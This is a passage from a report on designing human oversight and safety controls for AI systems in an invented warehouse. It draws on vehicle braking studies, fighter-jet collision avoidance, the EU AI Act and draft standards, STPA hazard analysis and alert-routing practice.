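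Their clothing could also be a problem. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three car models at 25 miles an hour towards a dummy on a dark or dimly lit crossing. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on roadworkers' clothing, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, when it slowed by more than 80%. Three cars are a small sample, and most warehouses are better lit. Even so, a warehouse that requires reflective vests should check whether its own trucks stop for people wearing them before it relies on automatic braking.

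The road studies provide good evidence for automatic braking when a driver has too little time, but no percentage that a warehouse could put in its safety plan.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that this happens when the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it in time, for instance because of disorientation or loss of consciousness under strong acceleration. A warning cannot help a pilot who is unconscious. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that reducing accidents substantially further would require a system that took control of the aircraft.

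The US Air Force began fitting such a system, Auto GCAS, to F-16 fighters in 2014. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the software prompts the pilot to act when it predicts a crash. If the pilot does nothing, the software takes temporary control, rolls the aircraft upright and starts a steep climb, then hands control back. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

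Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that crashes of this type cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them. Both organizations helped develop Auto GCAS. A "save" is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, made without a comparison group like the one in the car studies. The evidence for that judgement is still strong when a jet is diving with an unconscious pilot.

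The designers' priorities may be more useful to a warehouse than the number of saves. Airman Magazine lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. The automatic manoeuvre must not throw the aircraft out of controlled flight, and Air Combat Command adds that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. A pilot who expected needless interruptions in combat would want to switch the system off, which would remove its protection.

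A forklift designer could adopt the same order. The automatic stop must not tip the truck over or throw its load at the person it is meant to protect. It should not trigger when the driver is already turning away. Tuning the system to catch more potential collisions makes sense only after it meets both requirements.

This takes a lot of work. Niedober (2014) describes three decades of development, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports years of adjustments to predictions, altitude buffers and recovery manoeuvres, partly to reduce nuisance activations. Prediction was also easier for the aircraft in one respect, because mountains do not move, whereas a worker may step back, speed up or walk out from behind a rack. A climb normally takes an aircraft away from the danger, but a stopped forklift still blocks the aisle.

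### Undoing a wrong action and weighing the harms

For safety purposes, an action is reversible only if somebody can undo it before it causes harm. The forklift slow-down usually passes this test, since the driver can speed up again a few seconds later. A postponed brake inspection can be moved back to its old date, but the brakes may fail before anyone notices the change. So the company has to consider how soon somebody would discover a mistake, as well as whether the software allows it to be undone.

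A wrong action that is easy to undo may still be worth avoiding if it happens all day. To compare the two kinds of harm, let *p* be the probability that a truck will hit someone unless it slows. Let *M* be the harm of failing to slow in that case, and *W* the harm of slowing needlessly. Slowing does more good than harm, on average, when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. This is the same as

*p* > *W* ÷ (*M* + *W*).

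If a missed collision is 99 times as bad as a needless slow-down, the truck should slow whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. A needless emergency stop is a worse mistake than a needless slow-down because it could throw off the load. If a missed collision is only four times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 20%. The same software could therefore slow a truck gently on weaker evidence than it would need for an emergency stop.

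People have to choose the values of *M* and *W* by deciding how many interruptions are worth one prevented injury. The safety manager should make that choice openly instead of accepting a supplier's default settings. The software's probabilities also have to be accurate. If it estimates 1% when the true figure is 10%, it will leave trucks at full speed when they should slow.

The balance can favor letting an AI act alone in one part of a job but not in another. If the maintenance agent wrongly takes forklift 7 out of service, the warehouse loses a few hours' work, but if the agent returns it to service with worn brakes, somebody could die. It is therefore reasonable to let the agent take a forklift out of service by itself, but not return one.

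### When a person's check improves the decision

When there is time for a person to decide, a company may add an approval step because it assumes that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

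The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). A company that compares its supervisors with and without AI could therefore see a real improvement but miss the larger one it might get from AI alone. The loss was slightly bigger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a supervisor does when she approves or refuses.

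Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

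This is evidence against adding a human approver by default, but weaker evidence for removing one from a safety-critical decision. The experiments varied enormously in their results, and many used students or online workers. Average scores may also be a poor guide to rare, fatal errors. An approver who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases might still be worth having if she stops the agent from releasing a truck with no brakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation may be ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, in which case the useful comparison is with people alone.

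For the invented warehouse, the result suggests choosing the approver based on what that person can find out. A supervisor at a desk sees the same brake data as the maintenance agent and may judge it less well, while a mechanic who takes the wheel off has information the agent lacks. The company could have the supervisor, the mechanic and the agent separately assess the same past jobs, then compare their answers with what the workshop eventually found.

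Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it does clearly better, instead of having a person and the AI both make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments used such a fixed division. They showed a gain on average (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea is sensible but has little evidence to support it.

### The case for keeping AI out of the safety function

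None of this shows that AI should be the last protection between a truck and a worker. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, in the trade magazine EHS Today, argues that it never should be. AI may plan a robot's route, but a separate system should control whether the robot stops before reaching someone.

The argument starts from AI's unpredictability in unusual situations. Engineers rate a safety function by its performance level, a measure of how reliably it works, including when parts of it fail. A conventional function follows defined rules that engineers can verify, such as "cut the power if anything comes within two metres". If nobody can establish how an AI will behave in every situation, engineers cannot confidently give it a performance level.

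Independence matters as much as predictability. Suppose a robot uses one AI model both to steer and to stop, and the model mistakes a worker in a reflective vest for a shiny roll of film. The same error makes the robot steer towards the worker and fail to brake. A separate sensor that reacts to any object would stop the robot without identifying what was in front of it.

However, a conventional function protects people only from hazards that somebody thought of, even if it is independent and predictable. EHS Today describes an accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in 2018, when a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers received treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but the safety system did not account for what it was carrying. The magazine uses the accident to argue for assessing the risks of each site before installation,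 and says that a US standard for industrial mobile robots now requires companies that deploy them to do this.

The word "never" goes further than the law. The European Commission's draft guidelines accept that AI can be a safety component and attach duties to it. But the road evidence supports the magazine's caution about relying on AI alone. A system that prevents half of rear-end crashes greatly helps a driver who would otherwise rely on her eyes alone, but it would be alarming as the only thing that stops a driverless truck.

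### AI that only adds caution

A company can keep the conventional function and still let AI act, provided the AI can only restrict the trucks further. It may lower a truck's speed but not raise it above the fixed limit, and it may stop a truck but not cancel an emergency stop. The conventional function still works if the AI fails to detect a worker, and a false detection delays the truck by a few seconds.

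The strongest reason for this extra layer is that AI can sometimes act earlier. Suppose each truck in the invented warehouse has a conventional scanner that detects objects up to 2 m ahead and applies the brakes after 0.3 s. At 3 m/s the truck needs 3.15 m to stop, so the scanner detects a worker too late. The cameras above the aisle can detect a worker approaching a blind corner before the scanner can. If the AI has already slowed the truck to 1.5 m/s, the truck needs only about 1 m to stop, and the scanner can prevent the collision.

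Under this arrangement, the scanner can stop the truck in time only if the AI has already slowed it. If a tall pallet hides the worker from the cameras, the truck reaches the corner at 3 m/s and hits her. The company has to make the conventional safety function sufficient without the AI, for example by limiting speed at that corner to 2.2 m/s, from which the truck stops in 1.87 m. The AI may then slow the truck further, but the safety calculation should not count that reduction.

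EHS Today's *Need for Human Touch for Agentic AI in EHS* (2025) describes three other cautious actions proposed for AI agents: sealing off an area after detecting a chemical vapour, starting the ventilation, and revoking a welding permit when the air becomes unsafe. The article reports no trial of these uses.

Whether an action is cautious depends on the setting. Revoking a permit before a welder starts work is almost certainly safe, but sealing an area could trap somebody inside, and ventilation can feed a fire. Braking a truck may not be the cautious choice when another truck is close behind. As part of its hazard analysis, the company has to examine each action in its own setting before adding it to the list of actions the AI may carry out.

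The extra layer also adds safety only if drivers keep looking round corners rather than relying on it. A fixed speed limit gives some protection if they stop looking, because it applies even when nobody is paying attention.

### Assigning decisions in the warehouse

The answers to the four questions can conflict. A decision may leave no time for a person to be involved and also do serious harm if the AI gets it wrong. The company should then use a conventional safety function or change the workplace, for instance with a barrier or a slower route, instead of choosing the less bad of two unsafe arrangements. Human approval suits decisions that can wait, but each approval takes somebody's attention, so the company should require it only for the few decisions where a wrong action could hurt people and a person could improve the decision.

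The assignments below apply only to the invented warehouse. They are based partly on the road and aircraft evidence and partly on judgement. Another site could reasonably assign decisions differently. For instance, a warehouse with no mechanic on the night shift might leave faulty trucks parked until morning.

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a truck when an object enters its path | Conventional safety function | The time budget can be under a second, and a missed stop can kill |
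| Enforce the maximum speed at a blind corner | Conventional safety function | The limit has to hold when the cameras fail |
| Slow a truck further when cameras detect an approaching worker | Bounded action | There is no time for approval, and a gentle slow-down is easy to undo |
| Take a truck out of service after a brake fault code | Bounded action | A needlessly parked truck costs work but hurts nobody |
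| Reorder labels or standard parts up to a spending limit | Bounded action | A wrong order costs money, and somebody can return the goods |
| Return a truck to service after a brake fault | Approval by a mechanic | A wrong release can kill, and a mechanic can test the brakes |
| Postpone a brake inspection | Approval by a mechanic | The mistake may stay hidden until the brakes fail |
| Move fast-selling goods to racks beside the canteen door | Approval by the safety manager | The move sends more forklifts past people on foot, and it can wait |
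| Rearrange pallets after repeated near misses | Advice to the safety manager | She can visit the aisle and find causes that the cameras miss |
| Raise a speed limit or make the slow-down less sensitive | Advice to the safety manager | The change removes protection, and nothing is lost by taking time over it |

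## Writing human oversight into the system's design

Once a company has decided which actions an AI system may take, it still has to design the oversight. A line in the safety plan such as "the shift supervisor monitors the system" does not say what she should look for, how fast she has to respond or what she can do about a problem. A company can work these out in six steps:

1. List the ways harm can arise.
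2. Set the reaction time for each.
3. Choose an oversight measure that fits the time.
4. Specify the controls the measure needs.
5. Name the overseer, and check that she has the competence and authority.
6. Document the result, including how far the site's safety depends on her.

A company that starts at step 5 may find that it has given somebody a task nobody could do.

### Listing the ways harm can arise

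Analysts who look only for parts that might break will miss some accidents. For instance, a truck can hit a worker behind a tall pallet even when its cameras, software and brakes all work as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, is used to look for failures of control, with broken parts as only one possible cause.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The next steps are to identify when each command would be unsafe and what could cause that. The answers become requirements for particular controllers, which may be software or people.

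Negri (2026), who leads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* at an MIT workshop. Its example is a robot that carries goods among people in a logistics centre at up to 2 m/s. The most serious loss is the death or injury of a worker. To prevent it, the robot must always stay further from people than its braking distance. It must also slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m. In the original design, the human operator receives only periodic logs and so cannot tell how well the AI is recognising people at any given moment.

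STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action. Negri identified nine for the robot. The table gives one of these nine for each type, alongside examples for the invented warehouse's maintenance agent.

| Type of unsafe control action | Negri's robot | Maintenance agent takes a forklift out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No stop command when a person is within braking distance | A truck with worn brakes stays in use |
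| Given, and causes a hazard | The AI confidently gives a wrong description of its surroundings | The truck shuts down with a load in the air |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot sets off again with a person 0.8 m away | The truck keeps working until the end of the shift |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot stays stopped because of an object it has misidentified | The truck returns to work before a mechanic tests the brakes |

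Several of Negri's causes involve no broken part. Workers wear yellow vests that the AI was not trained to handle. Managers run 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and its response delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds, so a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 36 cm before the system responds, instead of 4 cm. A change in lighting reduces the AI's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, and nothing detects the decline.

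Negri derived eight safety requirements, seven of them for the robot's software and controllers. For example, the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds if it detects unfamiliar input or a deteriorating sensor. Only the eighth is for the human operator, who must have live figures on safety performance, and any deterioration of more than 5% must be investigated within 24 hours. She could not react in time to stop a robot that is about to hit someone, so she does not have to, but she can notice problems that develop over weeks.

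The details of such requirements need checking too. If the 5% threshold applied to accuracy, and the lighting reduced accuracy at a steady rate, more than two months would pass before anybody had to investigate. Another requirement is that the robot issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person. If the 100 milliseconds start only when the software recognises the person, the limit doesn't cover any delay in recognising her, which may be the larger problem when the system is overloaded.

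Negri proposes adding a software layer between the operator and the robot to meet the requirements. According to the presentation, this design satisfies all eight, but a 30-day pilot with ten robots is still to be scheduled. The example shows how STPA can find hazards that a list of faulty parts would miss, but it does not yet show that the proposed robot is safe.

### Setting the reaction time

For each scenario, the company compares the time budget with the time the overseer would need to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. It should measure the overseer's time on the busiest shift, because a test in a quiet office will underestimate it.

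Suppose a pallet blocks the camera at a blind corner in the invented warehouse, and the software sends the night supervisor an alert. If 200 of the 20,000 daily encounters between trucks and pedestrians happen at that corner, there is one about every seven minutes. The supervisor needs eight minutes to get there: two to notice the alert, one to understand it and five to walk. On average, at least one encounter will have happened before she arrives, so she cannot be the main protection. A fixed speed limit low enough for trucks to stop without help from the cameras gives her time to have the pallet moved.

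A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, includes the reaction timeframe in its section on risk management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the contents list from Germany's standards body, also has headings for cases where a person cannot intervene in real time and for "overload and conflict". Both problems can make a reasonable-looking reaction time unrealistic. If the supervisor receives six alerts in an eight-hour shift and each takes ten minutes to resolve, she spends one hour of the shift on alerts. If alerts arrive at random, about one in eight will come while she is handling another. Two blocked cameras could easily have the same cause, such as a late delivery that fills several aisles, which would make overlaps more common.

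### Choosing an oversight measure

The draft standard groups oversight measures into three categories. The examples in the table come from the invented warehouse.

| Measure | Example | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | The safety manager looks for patterns in last month's near misses | Problems that build up over days or weeks |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The night supervisor has a pallet moved after a blocked-camera alert | Hazards that software or a sensor can detect, with enough time to respond |
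| Continuous monitoring | Somebody watches the first week of a new truck route | Hazards that are hard to define in advance |

A retrospective review comes too late for the person hurt in the first accident, and alerts don't help when the system fails to detect a problem. Continuous monitoring can catch unexpected problems, but staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or roughly five full-time employees. The hypothetical warehouse has one supervisor per shift, so it could probably monitor continuously only during short trials.

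None of the three category names refers to approval before an action. When the maintenance agent proposes postponing a brake inspection, the company could treat the proposal as an alert to the mechanic, as long as the inspection date doesn't change until he answers.

Companies can use the draft as an outline, but following it has no special legal effect yet. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, says the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, reports that the first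 standard cited for the AI Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management rather than oversight.

The oversight standard may also be published with some known flaws. To speed up their AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed that some drafts could skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The bodies wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but CEN's entry for a companion draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.

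The international document ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on the same subject. Its draft has also been through a public enquiry, which ended in Germany on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

### Specifying the controls

The draft lists four functions that let a person intervene: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. Each needs its own design.

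Disregarding an output means leaving it without effect, so the supervisor can disregard a proposal to postpone an inspection only if unanswered proposals expire.

Overriding replaces the system's decision with a person's. If a mechanic keeps forklift 12 parked after the agent has declared it ready, the agent must not be able to release it again a few minutes later. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, explains that the AI Act's recitals call, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. A database lock that the agent has no permission to open is safer than an instruction to respect the mechanic's decision.

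The software has to keep a record of the earlier state so that a supervisor can reverse an agent's change. If the agent overwrites an inspection date and the old date isn't saved, the supervisor may notice the change but not know which date to restore.

The safe state takes more thought, because switching off a protective system can create a hazard. If the supervisor stops the AI that slows the forklifts, the forklifts should drop to a fixed low speed instead of returning to full speed. Stopping the maintenance agent should freeze its new orders but keep trucks with brake faults parked.

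The stop command also has to reach the machine. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop, and the robot does not detect that it has missed a command. Negri therefore requires the robot to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it does not, the command is repeated up to three times. A light on the supervisor's stop button should likewise come on only when the truck has stopped, not when she presses the button.

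### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to implement, or both. Article 26 covers the duties of deployers. Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces Article 14 in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025).

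As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state.

These duties do not require a person to approve every action. An automatic slow-down could meet them if the overseer can monitor it, change its settings and stop it safely.

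VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association, summarises deployers' duties. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, check that the input data suits the system's purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Even if the provider has built in a good stop button, only the deployer can make sure that someone on duty is authorised to press it.

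These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as workforce management and on 2 August 2028 for products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using driver-scoring software before 2 December 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without these duties applying.

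Forklifts are a separate case because the 2026 amendments removed machinery and its AI safety components from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, as Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* explains. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not directly cover the invented warehouse's slow-down, but the warehouse could use them as a specification when buying equipment.

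In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) reports that the European Parliament justified the exclusion by arguing that these industries already had detailed rules, so a second set would add cost and duplication. Social Europe's article, which takes a trade union position, objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules for AI. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. Avoiding duplication is a reasonable aim, but the objection is strong as long as the Machinery Regulation lacks equivalent rules.

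### Naming an overseer with authority

The overseer should be competent to handle the scenarios on the company's list. The night supervisor needs to know that tall pallets block the cameras and how to recognise worn brakes, which a general course on AI will not cover. She also needs to know what each alert means, which response is safe and when to call the mechanic.

The night supervisor in the invented warehouse also needs to be able to reduce risk without waiting for permission. She could close an aisle or lower the trucks' speed limit at once, but only the safety manager could raise the limit again. The maintenance agent can park a truck but not release one for the same reason. If the supervisor's pay depended on the number of pallets moved, she might not use her authority.

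US employers cannot transfer their obligations under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to a vendor or an algorithm, according to a law-firm article in the National Law Review. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no specific rules for AI in safety programmes, so its ordinary rules apply. For example, forklift drivers still need training, evaluation and certification even if their trucks have collision warnings.

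The article recommends deciding who reviews each alert, how quickly they must respond and what they have to do. It also advises employers to document their oversight and protect workers from retaliation for reporting AI failures. These are a law firm's recommendations and go further than any specific legal requirement for AI.

One article says that people should make the final decision to stop or restart work. This makes sense for restarting, because somebody has to confirm that the hazard has gone. It also makes sense for stops such as closing a department, but a truck with only a second to brake should not have to wait for a person's decision. The article itself gives a forklift slowing for a pedestrian as an example of useful AI.

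### How much risk reduction to credit to a person

Process plants use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how much protection people and equipment provide. Analysts start with how often a hazardous event happens, then multiply by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, described the method in its 2001 handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis*.

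Engineers commonly use a probability of 0.1 for a trained person responding to an alarm. If the hazard calls for a response ten times a year, the expected number of failures is

10 × 0.1 = 1 a year.

This may be acceptable if a failure spoils a batch of paint, but not if it is likely to kill someone.

The 0.1 is a planning assumption, not a measured error rate for warehouse supervisors. It applies only when the alarm is clear, the response is simple and practised, and the person has enough time to carry it out. A forklift driver with one second to respond to a buzzer does not meet these conditions, so the calculation should include no credit for her response, even though she will sometimes brake in time. With a failure rate of 0.1, somebody who had to respond to all 20 real near misses a day in the invented warehouse would still miss an average of two.

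Multiplying by 0.1 again for a second person is valid only if the two people fail independently. That would give 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 failures a year, or one every ten years. Suppose instead that both watch the same camera feed, and half of the first person's failures happen because a pallet hides the hazard. The second person cannot prevent those, so at least 0.5 failures a year remain, five times the calculated figure. The number could be higher still if each relies on the other to pay attention. A second person watching the same feed should therefore not be counted as an independent safeguard, though there is a better case for counting a mechanic who physically tests the brakes.

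The AI Act requires separate checks in one area, biometric identification. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. The draft standard also has a heading on these reviewers' independence.

An overseer who acts only on the AI's alerts also depends on the AI. If the cameras miss a worker, the slow-down fails and the overseer gets no alert. The company therefore cannot count the slow-down and the overseer as two protections against that failure.

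### Documenting the result

The record should show someone who did not design the system why the company chose each measure. Two entries for the invented warehouse might look like this.

| Step | Camera blocked at a blind corner | Agent proposes postponing an inspection of worn brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Truck does not slow for a worker | Brakes fail on a truck in use |
| Reaction time | One hour, because a fixed speed limit protects the corner | Until the inspection's original date |
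| Measure | Alert to the supervisor | Approval by a mechanic |
| Controls | Close the aisle or lower the speed limit | Refuse, or park the truck |
| Overseer | Named supervisor on each shift | Named mechanic, with a named deputy |
| Risk credit | None: the speed limit has to be sufficient | Up to a tenfold reduction, if he inspects the brakes himself |

The company should review the record when the conditions it is based on change. If the company doubled the number of trucks or removed the fixed speed limit, the one-hour reaction time would no longer be justified.

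Logs should be kept for as long as people may need them to investigate a decision. CEN's draft on logging says that, for irreversible harm, providers should make sure the logs remain available until people can identify the harm and its cause. If brakes fail four months after an inspection was postponed, but the software deletes logs after 30 days, investigators cannot use the logs to find out who agreed to the postponement.

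A complete record can still describe oversight that does not work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists offer a simple way to show compliance but may not achieve the AI Act's goal of reducing risks. No checklist could be exhaustive, because requirements for overseers' skills and working hours could always be more specific. It is unclear how often companies should reassess their oversight. The record therefore needs to include evidence from tests of the overseers as well as a completed checklist.

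### Two objections to relying on overseers

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. According to Green, people are often unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed system because officials and the public believe that somebody will correct it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

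Part of Green's argument applies well to warehouses. A supplier whose cameras miss too many workers could point to the supervisor as the safeguard, and the company might buy a system it would otherwise reject. However, Green studied government algorithms, whose overseers often have to judge uncertain predictions about people. A mechanic can find out much more easily whether the AI is wrong, by taking off a wheel and measuring the brake. A forklift can also stop while people investigate, whereas delaying a welfare payment may itself cause harm.

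The AI Act also partly addresses Green's objection. Article 14 presents oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, and human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. But a company can still use the overseer to excuse weak engineering. It can check for this by recalculating the risk without counting any reduction from her oversight. If the risk is then unacceptable, the system's safety depends on her performance, and the company needs strong evidence before using the system that she can do the job.

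Madeleine Clare Elish makes a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator of a complex system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to think that a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

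The night supervisor could end up in the same position. If the slow-down fails and a truck hits someone, investigators will find her name on the rota as the overseer. They may first ask why she did not intervene, and only later whether she had an alert, enough time and a working control.

Companies have to name a supervisor because a task that belongs to everyone may not get done. In the United States, the employer keeps its legal duty whoever the supervisor is, but it can still discipline her to make an accident look like her personal mistake. The record protects her better if it lists the failures she cannot detect and the hazards that move too fast for her to stop, and names the manager who accepted those limits. She should see the record before she accepts the role, and be able to refuse the role if the controls are missing.

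## Getting AI safety findings to the right person in a warehouse

A night supervisor can close a dangerous aisle only if she learns of the danger in time. If the software also alerts her to hundreds of harmless events, she may never get to the alert that matters. The company therefore needs rules for who receives each finding, how soon that person must respond and what happens if nobody does. A finding is anything the software detects that may need a response, such as a near miss, a blocked camera or a brake fault.

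### One finding from camera to closure

In the invented warehouse, a reversing forklift nearly hits a worker scanning a label in aisle 14 at 10:14 on a Tuesday. Two cameras record it. The software estimates the distance and speed and scores the encounter as a probable near miss.

The software then filters the alerts, merging the two from the cameras into one. It also has to handle trucks that linger at the edge of the danger zone and set off the same alert every few seconds, which process engineers call chattering. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, lists deadbands, filters and delays as the main remedies for nuisance alarms. With a deadband, an alert that starts when a truck comes within 1 m of a person might reset only when the truck is 2 m away. Detection is often least reliable at the edge of the zone. In *A Blind Zone Alert System based on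 Intra-vehicular Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015), an experiment with Bluetooth sensors on cars, most false alarms and missed detections occurred when the other vehicle was just entering or leaving the zone.

The software then groups the new near miss with three others from aisle 14 earlier that month, because a safety manager who sees four separate reports on four mornings may close each as a one-off. But a truck with worn brakes could have near misses in four different aisles, and these would look unrelated unless the software also grouped reports by truck.

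A finding's priority depends on how bad the outcome could be and how much time there is to prevent it. Process plants usually set priorities this way too, according to NIH. The software's confidence is a separate matter, so a possible brake failure should be checked sooner than a definite torn label.

The software now has to choose whom to notify. The truck and the worker have both left, so there is nothing left to stop, but four near misses suggest that the cause is still there. The software therefore sends the shift supervisor a request to check the aisle within 30 minutes and lower its speed limit if something blocks the drivers' view. It sends the grouped finding to the safety manager, who has a week to remove the cause.

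If the supervisor has not acted by 10:45, the finding escalates. On the day shift, it can go to the safety manager. At night she is asleep and there is no second supervisor, so a procedure that only contacts more people would soon have nobody left to contact. It is safer for the software to lower the aisle's speed limit automatically and keep it low until somebody has looked into the finding.

On Wednesday the safety manager visits the aisle, finds that staff have been stacking the afternoon's deliveries at the corner, and moves the stacking area. The software may then show the task as complete, but only because somebody ticked a box. If moving the pallets had achieved nothing and near misses still happened at random at the old rate of one a week, there would be a 37% chance of a week without any, but only about a 2% chance of four such weeks in a row. She should therefore keep the finding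 open for a month and meanwhile ask the people who work there whether the corner is better. She should also check that the pallets are not blocking a camera in their new place, since a blocked camera would also record no near misses.

### Who receives which findings

The time budget narrows the choice of recipient. This table gives the routes for the invented warehouse.

| Time available | Recipient | Example of a finding | Response | If nobody responds |
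|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Driver | A worker is in the truck's path | Brake or steer away | A conventional safety function stops the truck |
| Minutes | Shift supervisor | A pallet blocks the camera at a blind corner | Have the pallet moved, or close the aisle | The software lowers the speed limit further |
| Hours | Maintenance | A truck reports a brake fault | Test and repair the brakes | The truck stays parked |
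| Days or weeks | Safety manager and worker representatives | One aisle has four near misses in a month | Change the layout, the route or the speed limit | The temporary limit stays, and a senior manager receives the overdue finding |

The driver has no time to read that alert, so it has to be a sound or a light. It can also go to the person in danger. *Toolbox Spotter* (2021) describes a camera system for heavy machinery that warns the operator and nearby pedestrians, giving both a chance to react.

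Some findings need two recipients. Slaugenhaupt's *From managing to optimizing alarms* discusses a pressure sensor that detects a fault in its own electronics. Maintenance staff will replace it, but if the reading is critical, the control room operators also need to know so that they can switch to a backup. Similarly, if a camera lens in a warehouse is dirty, maintenance has hours to clean it, but the supervisor needs to know immediately that trucks will not slow for people in that aisle.

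For everyone except the driver, the message should contain:

- the place, the time and any truck involved
- what the software detected, and what it could not see
- the evidence, such as a short clip, the estimated distance and earlier findings from the same place
- the action required, and who is responsible for it
- the deadline
- what will happen if nobody answers.

The night supervisor might receive this:

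> Pallets have blocked camera 6 at the north end of aisle 14 since 02:10, so trucks no longer slow automatically for people at this corner. The last clear image is attached. Night supervisor, have the pallets moved or close the aisle by 02:25. Otherwise the speed limit here will drop to walking pace at 02:25 until you confirm that the camera is clear.

A finding in the warehouse should stay open, and its timer should keep running, after the supervisor reads the message, until the camera has a clear view again. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) describes a similar arrangement on traditional alarm panels in process plants. The operator presses a button to silence the buzzer, but the light stays on until the plant returns to normal.

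### The alert load

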